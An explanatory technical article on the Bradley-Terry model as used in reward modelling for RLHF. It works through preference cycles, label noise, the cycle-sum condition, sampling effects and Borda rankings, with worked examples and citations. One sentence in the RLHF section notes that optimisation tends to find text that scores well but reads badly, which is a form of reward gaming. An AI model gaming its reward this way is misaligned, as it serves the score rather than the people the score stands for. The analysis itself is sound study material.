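# Intransitive preferences, noisy labels and the Bradley-Terry model

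## What is a Bradley-Terry preference model, and how is it trained on human comparisons?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two options. It assigns each option a number, and the difference between the two numbers determines how likely people are to choose one over the other. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, wines, academic journals and universities. Developers of large language models use it to turn human comparisons of a model's answers into a score, then train the model to increase that score. The network that produces the score is a reward model, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley-Terry version the most common.

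Scores rank all the answers to a question from worst to best, but human choices don't always fit a ranking. A reader may pick answer A over B, B over C, and then C over A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. The cycle may reflect what people really want, which the scores would then partly miss. But it may also come from haste or chance, in which case scores that ignore it are probably a better guide to people's preferences.

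### From comparisons to rewards

To collect training data, researchers show people (labellers) a prompt with two or more responses and ask them to pick the one they prefer. They could instead ask labellers to score each response out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early on and found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions, while comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight points, but almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

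For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT team had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. A strict ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so these pairs are always consistent with each other, even if the labeller would have made inconsistent choices when shown the pairs one at a time.

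Write *p* for the preference probability, the chance that response A wins against response B for a given prompt. The log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*): zero at an even split, positive if A is the favourite, negative if B is. The Bradley-Terry model sets the log odds equal to a difference between two rewards:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r(A) - r(B)$$

Solving for *p* gives the form that appears in most machine-learning papers:

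$$p = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose response A has a reward of 1.5 and response B has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the odds of people choosing A are *e* to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and they should choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability because the model uses only the difference between rewards. A single reward therefore doesn't show whether a response is good. Doubling the original rewards to 3 and 1 doubles the difference to 2 and raises the probability to 88%.

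*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one explanation for the randomness in the model. Each response has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias to it, and the labeller always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a labeller's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across the population, a randomly drawn labeller chooses according to the formula above. The same formula also fits a single person whose judgement varies from one occasion to the next. The formula alone therefore can't tell us whether the randomness comes from differences between people or variation within one person, which will matter when preferences are circular.

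Ernst Zermelo devised the formula to rate chess players, in a paper cited as 1928 or 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928*. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought it into modern AI training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

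### Training the reward model

Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this quantity, the negative log-likelihood, over the whole data set.

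| Reward lead of A over B | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Widening an already large score gap reduces the loss only slightly if the label favors the higher-scoring response, but increases it much more if the label favors the other. If ten people compare the same two responses and seven choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is log(7/3), or about 0.85, above B's, which gives A a predicted probability of exactly 70%. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which counted in the loss as half a label for each response.

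A pair of responses rarely gets ten labels. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the model. A public leaderboard ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, so it could estimate a separate score for each. In reward modelling, a typical response is compared only once, with one other response. A data set of *N* responses then holds only *N*/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate *N* separate scores, and a table of those scores would be useless for a response that nobody had compared.

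A neural network gets round this by computing the reward from the text. Developers usually attach a small extra layer to an existing language model, which reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. They run the network on both responses, subtract one reward from the other, and apply the loss to the difference. Because all responses share the same network, a label on one pair shifts the rewards of thousands of others, and the network can score text it has never seen. Sharing also means that labels can conflict even if every response appears in just one comparison. The recorded labels cannot form a circle in that case, so any conflict is between similar responses rather than identical ones.

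### Using the reward to train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the labeller. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response, π for the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> for the reference model, training maximises the average of

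$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term grows when the new model gives a response much more probability than the reference model did, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues use this penalty because it preserves variety and keeps the text within the range where the reward model is reliable. In their experiments, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic while the labellers judged only style.

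*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states as a theorem that, in the best possible solution, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained model at β = 1 produces the higher-reward one about 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the odds in the human comparisons. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A 73% preference among labellers then becomes near-certainty in the model's behaviour, so even a small error in the reward can have large effects.

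*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of the final training of language models, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where no human preferences are needed.

### Three meanings of "cycle"

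Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) applies this definition to "a person, group, or society". That breadth causes trouble because people use the word "cycle" for circular preferences in a data set, in one person's mind, or in a collective vote.

A label cycle is a set of recorded choices in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Chance alone can produce one. If three responses are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will end in a label cycle. Real differences in quality make cycles less common but don't eliminate them. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model still predicts a label cycle in about 13% of triples. Under the model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the three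 rewards are. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that this property is itself enough to derive the model.

One person's choice probabilities can also form a cycle. For example, someone asked the same three questions hundreds of times might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. More repetitions would make the estimates of these percentages more precise, but would not remove the cycle.

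A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose one voter ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a loop of responses in which each beats the next with a probability above one half. The term applies both to one person who wavers and to a group that disagrees. Preferences are intransitive when their probabilities contain a majority cycle. A cycle in the labels is weaker evidence of intransitivity than it looks, because we can't tell from a single label per pair whether the underlying probability was 95%, 55% or 45%.

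### Contradictory labels and flip noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, but individual labels often contradict each other. The model predicts probabilities, so a 73% preference for one response implies that 27% of labels will favour the other, even if no labeller makes a mistake. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model favoured the response with the lower reward. Human labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard, that agreement rate would correspond to a preference probability of about 84%, or a reward gap of 1.6.

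When each item has its own reward, the classical fitting procedure gives finite rewards only if the labels contain some contradictions. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Perfectly consistent labels fail this condition. If A wins every comparison, widening the gap between its reward and the others' always lowers the loss, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

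Mistakes in recording or reading come on top of this. The simplest account of them is flip noise, an error process that reverses each label with the same fixed probability *e*, regardless of which responses are involved. A recorded choice of A then arises either from a true choice of A that survived or from a true choice of B that flipped. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) gives the resulting probability as

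$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With 10% flip noise, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 82%. The noise moves every probability towards one half, but none crosses it as long as the flip rate *e* is below one half. Given enough labels, flip noise therefore cannot create or hide a majority cycle. It does make reward gaps look smaller, and on a single pair, a 90% preference with 10% flips is indistinguishable from an 82% preference with no flips.

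Christiano and colleagues built this kind of error into their model because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers added flip noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0 to 50% of comparisons before training Bradley-Terry reward models. The average reward gap halved at a swap rate of about 16% for one network and 33% for another. Accuracy at picking the better response did not fall at the same rate, much as one would expect from the formula.

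Real labelling errors may not be spread evenly across comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates random flips separately from flips that depend on features of the responses and flips of clear-cut comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers labellers who miss a flaw because finding it takes effort, so that a fluent but misleading answer gets about as many votes as a sound one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those votes gives the two answers nearly equal rewards, and collecting more labels from equally hurried people will only confirm that estimate.

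## Which preferences can a Bradley-Terry model represent?

A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce any single preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the gap between two rewards can be any size. With three responses, it can't always reproduce all three pairwise preferences. The reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but people's actual preference between A and C may be quite different from what that sum implies.

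Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt and choose as follows.

| Comparison | Preference probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| Once around the circle | | 121.5 to 1 (product) | 4.80 (sum) |

Each response beats the next with a probability above one half, so this is a majority cycle. The last entry, 4.80, is the sum of the log odds around the cycle, called the cycle sum. It determines whether any rewards can reproduce the three probabilities.

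### The cycle-sum condition

The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that people have compared. Suppose the graph is connected and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Xing proves that rewards reproducing all the probabilities then exist if and only if the cycle sum is zero for every cycle in the graph.

One half of the proof takes a line. If rewards exist, each log odds is a difference between two of them, and around a circle everything cancels:

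$$[r(A)-r(B)]+[r(B)-r(C)]+[r(C)-r(A)]=0$$

The example has a cycle sum of 4.80, so no rewards fit it.

Conversely, suppose every cycle sum is zero. We can give any one response, O, a reward of 0. The reward of any other response is then the sum of the log odds along a path in the graph from it to O, with the sign changed for any comparison crossed backwards. Each response gets exactly one reward because every path gives the same total: going out by one path and back by another makes a closed walk, which breaks up into cycles that each sum to zero.

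These rewards give the right probabilities. If people have compared responses A and B, one route from A to O goes first to B and then follows B's route, so the log odds of A over B equal the reward of A minus the reward of B, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Choosing a starting response other than O only adds the same constant to every reward.

Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove the same result for sports tournaments in *The Network HHD*, and their proof shows how strict the condition is. They pick just enough comparisons to connect all the competitors without closing a circle. Those comparisons fix the rewards, and each further comparison closes a circle, so its probability must exactly match the one the rewards predict. With nine responses, eight comparisons fix the rewards, which leaves 28 probabilities that have to match. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons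 data*, by Singh and Davidov, gives the number of independent conditions as (*K*−1)(*K*−2)/2 when every pair of *K* responses is compared. Checking circles of three is enough in that case, because any longer circle splits into triangles.

Most data sets for reward models contain hardly any such tests. A typical response appears in a single comparison, so the comparison graph consists of separate pairs with no circles, and the condition holds automatically. A Bradley-Terry model can then fit every recorded pair perfectly and still be badly wrong about pairs nobody compared. In the example, a researcher who asked people to compare only A with B and B with C would notice nothing odd and would predict that almost 99% of people prefer A to C, when 60% actually prefer C.

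### Cycles must be equally likely in both directions

For three responses, the condition can also be written with probabilities in place of logarithms. With A ≻ B standing for "A is chosen over B", it becomes

$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)=P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C)$$

If people label each pair once and independently, the left side is the probability of the label cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. The model therefore allows label cycles but requires both directions to be equally likely.

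In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 48.6%, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4%. Almost half of all labelled triples would form a cycle in one direction, and one in 250 in the other. Strang and colleagues call a tournament that satisfies the condition "arbitrage free", by analogy with a currency market in which nobody can profit by exchanging currencies in a circle. The example isn't arbitrage free, because a gambler who bet at even odds on the more common direction against the other would profit on average.

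In Luce's version of the theory, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, every option has a positive weight, and its chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward is the logarithm of the weight. The model's product form reflects the assumption that people give a response the same weight whatever they compare it with. If C has an advantage only when people see it next to A, a single weight cannot express it.

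Some data sets meet the condition because of how developers built them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response independently from another, for example a strong and a weak language model. The odds of A over B then always equal A's weight divided by B's, where a response's weight is its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore represent such data exactly, but this isn't evidence that human preferences have the same form, because the data can be built without any human comparing responses.

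### The model also excludes many transitive preferences

The condition rules out much more than majority cycles. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the odds are 9 to 1 in each comparison, so the model requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 81/82, or about 0.988. If only 95% prefer A to C, the majority preferences still give the ranking A, B, C, but a Bradley-Terry model can't match all three probabilities.

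Two conditions weaker than the Bradley-Terry model's help to sort these cases. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A is favoured over B and B over C, then A is favoured over C by at least the larger of those two margins. The weaker of the two conditions requires only that there is no majority cycle.

| A over C, with the other two at 0.9 | Cycle sum | Bradley-Terry | Strong stochastic transitivity | No majority cycle |
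|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 3.01 | no | no | yes |
| 0.4 | 4.80 | no | no | no |

Any preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model are strongly transitive, and any strongly transitive preferences are free of majority cycles. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists further classes in between. One consists of all models that assign scores and use an increasing curve, logistic or not, to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution, would put A over C at about 99.5% instead of 98.8%, so part of the Bradley-Terry model's restrictions comes from the choice of curve.

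A different curve would let the model fit the 0.95 case, but not every transitive preference. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) describe buyers choosing among four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Comfort also decreases from car 1 to car 4. If one car travels at least 10 kilometres per litre more than the other, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they decide on comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 with probability 7/8. Car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 2 always beats car 4 because it uses much less fuel.

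These choices are strongly transitive, but no scores can produce them. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that car 1 must lead car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, yet the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. The buyers weigh two qualities, and one number per car cannot represent both. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items from four upwards, some strongly transitive preferences differ from every model of this type by at least a fixed average distance, which does not depend on the number of items.

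A large cycle sum is therefore poor evidence of a majority cycle. Singh and Davidov make this point by adding a circular part to preferences that fit the model. If the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, adding *b* to each step of the circle A, B, C, A changes them to 1 + *b*, 1 + *b* and 2 − *b*. The Bradley-Terry model fails for any nonzero *b*. Strong transitivity holds until *b* reaches 0.5, and a majority cycle appears only when *b* exceeds 2, where the cycle sum, 3*b*, exceeds 6. The preferences in the first table form a majority cycle with a sum of only 4.80.

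Labelling errors are enough to break the condition. For example, if preferences fit the model exactly, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988, flip noise that reverses 10% of the labels changes the recorded probabilities to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89. From the first two, the model would predict 0.954 for the third, and the cycle sum rises from zero to about 0.94. The true preferences still fit a Bradley-Terry model, and the majority preference in each pair is unchanged.

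Uneven attention has a similar effect. Xing multiplies each true reward gap by the attention people pay to that comparison. If they pay equal attention to every comparison, this only rescales the rewards. If they notice the full gaps between A and B and between B and C but only half the gap between A and C, the cycle sum is no longer zero. A majority still prefers the better response in each pair, because shrinking a gap does not reverse it.

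Rewards can be biased even when every cycle sum is zero. Suppose labellers favour familiar formatting, and this adds a fixed bonus to some responses. The bonus cancels around every cycle, just as real quality does, so a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly but includes the bias in its rewards.

Experiments on human choice suggest that preferences often don't fit a Bradley-Terry model even when they contain no majority cycle. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which models based on score differences fit badly, though one of those studies concluded that strong stochastic transitivity usually holds. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found many violations of strong transitivity but little evidence for violations of the weaker condition. The two accounts disagree about strong transitivity, but both are consistent with many preferences forming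 a ranking and still not fitting the model.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) object to the assumption that log odds add, so that the log odds of A beating C equal the log odds of A beating B plus the log odds of B beating C. In one of their examples, the best player has a slight edge over both others, and the second player has a large edge over the third. If a slight edge means winning 55% of games, a large edge means winning 95%, and all pairs play equally often, the second player wins the most games overall and gets the highest Elo rating, even though the best player beats them more often than not.

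Their alternative gives each player a strength and a consistency. The log odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. When all consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so the game stays transitive, but the log odds no longer have to add up. The 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 case from the table fits if B has a consistency of about 1.49, A and C have a consistency of 1, and adjacent strengths are 1.47 apart. B then beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably than its strength alone would suggest.

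Bertrand and colleagues fitted this model to results from a database of 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, every consistency was positive, which means the game was fully transitive. StarCraft II, a strategy game known for rock-paper-scissors tactics, looked less transitive than chess even for pairs with more than 200 matches. The filter leaves out most pairs, and players who meet that often tend to be elite, so the result may not extend to mismatched opponents. The chess result does show that players can have a single ranking even when their log odds don't add up.

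### Matching majorities is easier than matching probabilities

A developer may sometimes have a much weaker requirement, that the reward be higher for whichever response the majority prefers, whether that majority is 60% or 95%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is split exactly evenly, rewards that match every majority exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. The result covers any scalar reward (a single number per response), however it relates to probabilities.

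A cycle makes such rewards impossible, since A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. If every response lost to another, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses this would eventually lead back to an earlier one, forming a cycle. Rewards can therefore be assigned by giving the unbeaten response the highest reward and repeating the process with the rest.

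Liu and colleagues also show that any majority cycle contains one of length three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument applies to longer cycles, so a search for majority cycles only needs to check triples, if people have compared every pair.

Their abstract states the theorem as a condition for a reward model to represent human preferences, which is true of the direction of each majority but not of the probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model is meant to reproduce, as the 0.95 case shows. The difference matters in RLHF because the penalised objective depends on the size of reward gaps as well as their order. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bradley-Terry training finds an ordering that matches the majorities when one exists. In the Elo example, such an ordering exists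 but a chess player is still misranked.

### A larger network does not help, but more information can

A larger reward model can tell apart responses that a smaller one confuses, which may well improve its predictions. But it still outputs one number for each prompt and response, so it cannot exactly fit preferences with a non-zero cycle sum. The proof of the cycle-sum condition made no assumption about where the numbers come from, so even a table with a separate, freely chosen reward for every possible response would fail on the example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also concludes that a non-zero cycle sum rules out any exact reward, even when a network's internal representation keeps all responses distinct. Collecting more labels would not fix the poor fit either, because it would only measure the 4.80 more precisely.

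Giving the network another input can help. Reward models already take the prompt as an input. People may prefer a long answer to one question and a short answer to another without contradiction, because the reward depends on the question as well as the answer. The identity of the person judging can also be an input.

Pooling the preferences of Condorcet's three voters (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) produces three majorities of 2/3 and a cycle sum of about 2.08, so no single set of rewards fits. But a reward that depends on the voter can match all their choices arbitrarily closely. For instance, if the first voter's rewards for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, the model gives each of that voter's choices a probability of more than 99%.

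The three groups don't have to be the same size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that three types of annotator with these rankings produce a majority cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, 65% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

However, knowing the annotator would not fully explain the example of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Anyone with a strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Condorcet's voters reach this limit, but the probabilities in the example add up to 2.4. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses an equivalent inequality to test whether patients' choices could come from a shifting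 mixture of rankings. The limit also holds if every annotator is noisy but fits a Bradley-Terry model, because such a person chooses between each pair as if drawing a ranking at random. So at least some people in the example must individually depart from the model.

Preferences could be intransitive because people use different criteria for different pairs. Suppose people compare A with B and B with C on accuracy, where A, B and C have rewards of 4.39, 2.20 and 0. A and C differ so much in length that people compare them on brevity, where C's reward is 0.41 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards give a probability of 0.9 that people prefer A to B, 0.9 that they prefer B to C, and 0.6 that they prefer C to A. A model that receives the criterion as an input can represent all three preferences with one reward per criterion for each response.

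This would work only if the preference data recorded the criterion or labellers followed a stated one. If labellers switch criteria depending on which two responses they are comparing, and nobody records which criterion they used, the model has to infer it from both responses together. Its output is then no longer a reward for either response alone.

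## What does a Bradley-Terry model learn from comparisons that form a cycle?

A Bradley-Terry model can still be trained on preferences that form a cycle. No rewards reproduce these preferences, but some usually give the lowest average loss. The learned rewards are a compromise that depends on what people prefer, which pairs the developer asked about, and how often the developer asked about each pair.

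### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose many people compare a fixed set of responses to one prompt. Write *p<sub>ij</sub>* for the probability that they choose response *i* over response *j*, and *n<sub>ij</sub>* for the number of times they compare the two. Assume for now that every response has its own freely adjustable reward, and that there are enough labels for the observed shares to equal the probabilities. A small increase in the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* then changes the total loss at the rate

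$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-p_{ij}\big]$$

At the lowest point this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of comparisons the model predicts response *i* will win, and the right side is the number it actually wins. These equations constrain only the totals, so the model can overestimate a response's wins against one rival and underestimate them against another, as long as the errors cancel.

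Chess ratings reach the same solution one game at a time. After each game, the Elo system raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is more surprising. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) points out that the ratings stop drifting on average when every player's predicted wins match the actual ones. It also proves that exactly one set of ratings does this, apart from adding a constant to all of them, if the comparison graph is connected, even for intransitive games.

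In the simplest cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If every pair is compared equally often, each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so it wins half overall. The fitted model must match these overall win rates, and only equal rewards do so. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a data set of just three labels, A over B, B over C and C over A, also produces three equal rewards.

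The average loss per label is 0.693, the same as from predicting 50% for every pair, whereas predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637. Even if each response beat the next 99% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model would still predict 50% for every pair and its average loss would still be 0.693, compared with 0.056 for the true probabilities.

### The rewards depend on how often people compare each pair

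The earlier example, with preferences of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, is less symmetric, so the learned rewards are not all equal. If people compare all three pairs equally often, A wins on average 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 of every two comparisons it appears in, B wins 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and C wins 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

B wins exactly half its comparisons, so its reward lies midway between the other two. Setting B's reward to 0, A's to *a* and C's to −*a* leaves one equation:

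$$\sigma(a)+\sigma(2a)=1.3$$

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.42, which makes the two terms 0.60 and 0.70. The model predicts that 70% of people prefer A to C, but only 40% do.

Now suppose people compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs. For each comparison with B, response A wins 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.9 times out of 11, and the equation becomes

$$\sigma(a)+10\,\sigma(2a)=4.9$$

This gives *a* ≈ −0.11, so the rewards of A, B and C are now about −0.11, 0 and 0.11. The order has reversed although nobody's preferences have changed.

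| Comparison | True preference | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, A–C ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If people compare each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks A first, B second and C third, which matches both 90% majorities but not the 60% one. If they compare A with C four times as often as each of the other pairs, A wins an average of 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 out of every 5 comparisons it appears in, and all three rewards are equal. Above that ratio, the order reverses and the model matches only the 60% majority, because most of the labels, and therefore most of the loss, come from the A–C pair.

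Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that whenever the log odds don't add up, there are two ways of choosing the pairs that give different final ratings. Their proof uses sets of comparisons that contain no cycle, which the model can always match exactly. In the example, leaving out one pair gives such a set.

| Pairs people compare | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
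| A–B and B–C | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | A |
| B–C and C–A | −2.60 | 0 | −2.20 | B |
| C–A and A–B | 2.20 | 0 | 2.60 | C |

Any of the three responses can get the highest reward, depending on how often each pair is compared. Collecting more labels in the same proportions won't remove this effect. If the preferences satisfied the cycle-sum condition, the choice of pairs would affect only how precisely the rewards can be estimated.

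### Equal sampling ranks responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. In the example, A scores 0.65, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.35, and the rewards under equal sampling have the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the two orders always agree if people compare every pair equally often.

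A short argument shows why. With equal sampling, response *i*'s predicted wins are the sum of σ(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*) over its rivals. Add the half-win it would expect against a copy of itself, and the sum runs over all the responses:

$$F(r_i)=\sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

*F* is the same function for every response, and it increases with the reward. The fitting equations set *F*(*r<sub>i</sub>*) equal to the response's actual wins plus one half, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

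The argument extends to a common way of gathering data, in which a language model writes both responses independently. Responses the model writes often then appear in more comparisons, so the rewards follow a weighted Borda score, the probability of beating a response drawn at random from that model. Suppose the model writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. If a comparison between two copies of the same response counts as half a win for each, the weighted scores in the example are 0.52 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.44 for C. B now comes first, mainly because it does well against C, which the model writes most often.

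A Borda order can put the wrong response first even when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Then 51% prefer A to B and 51% prefer A to C, but everyone prefers B to C. The Borda scores are 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B and 0.245 for C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with each pair sampled equally often gives B a reward about 0.71 higher than A's, and predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A when 49% do.

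RLHF can magnify this gap. At β = 0.1, RLHF makes B about 1,200 times as likely as A if the reference model generated them equally often. Liu and colleagues note that a language model trained hard to maximize a reward may settle on a single response that is not the Condorcet winner.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. B is everyone's first or second choice and almost half the population puts A last, so B may be the better compromise. But the Borda score can also hide strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though low-income users badly need the information and the others would find it only a minor inconvenience.

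In that example, family income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that comparisons alone cannot always recover the average value of a response across hidden contexts, even with unlimited labels. The orders agree if the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response, which is a fairly strong condition.

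An experiment on artificial data tested the theory. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number, while one above 0.8 was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than one at 0.79, but its Borda score is only 0.5, compared with 0.89 for the option at 0.79. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

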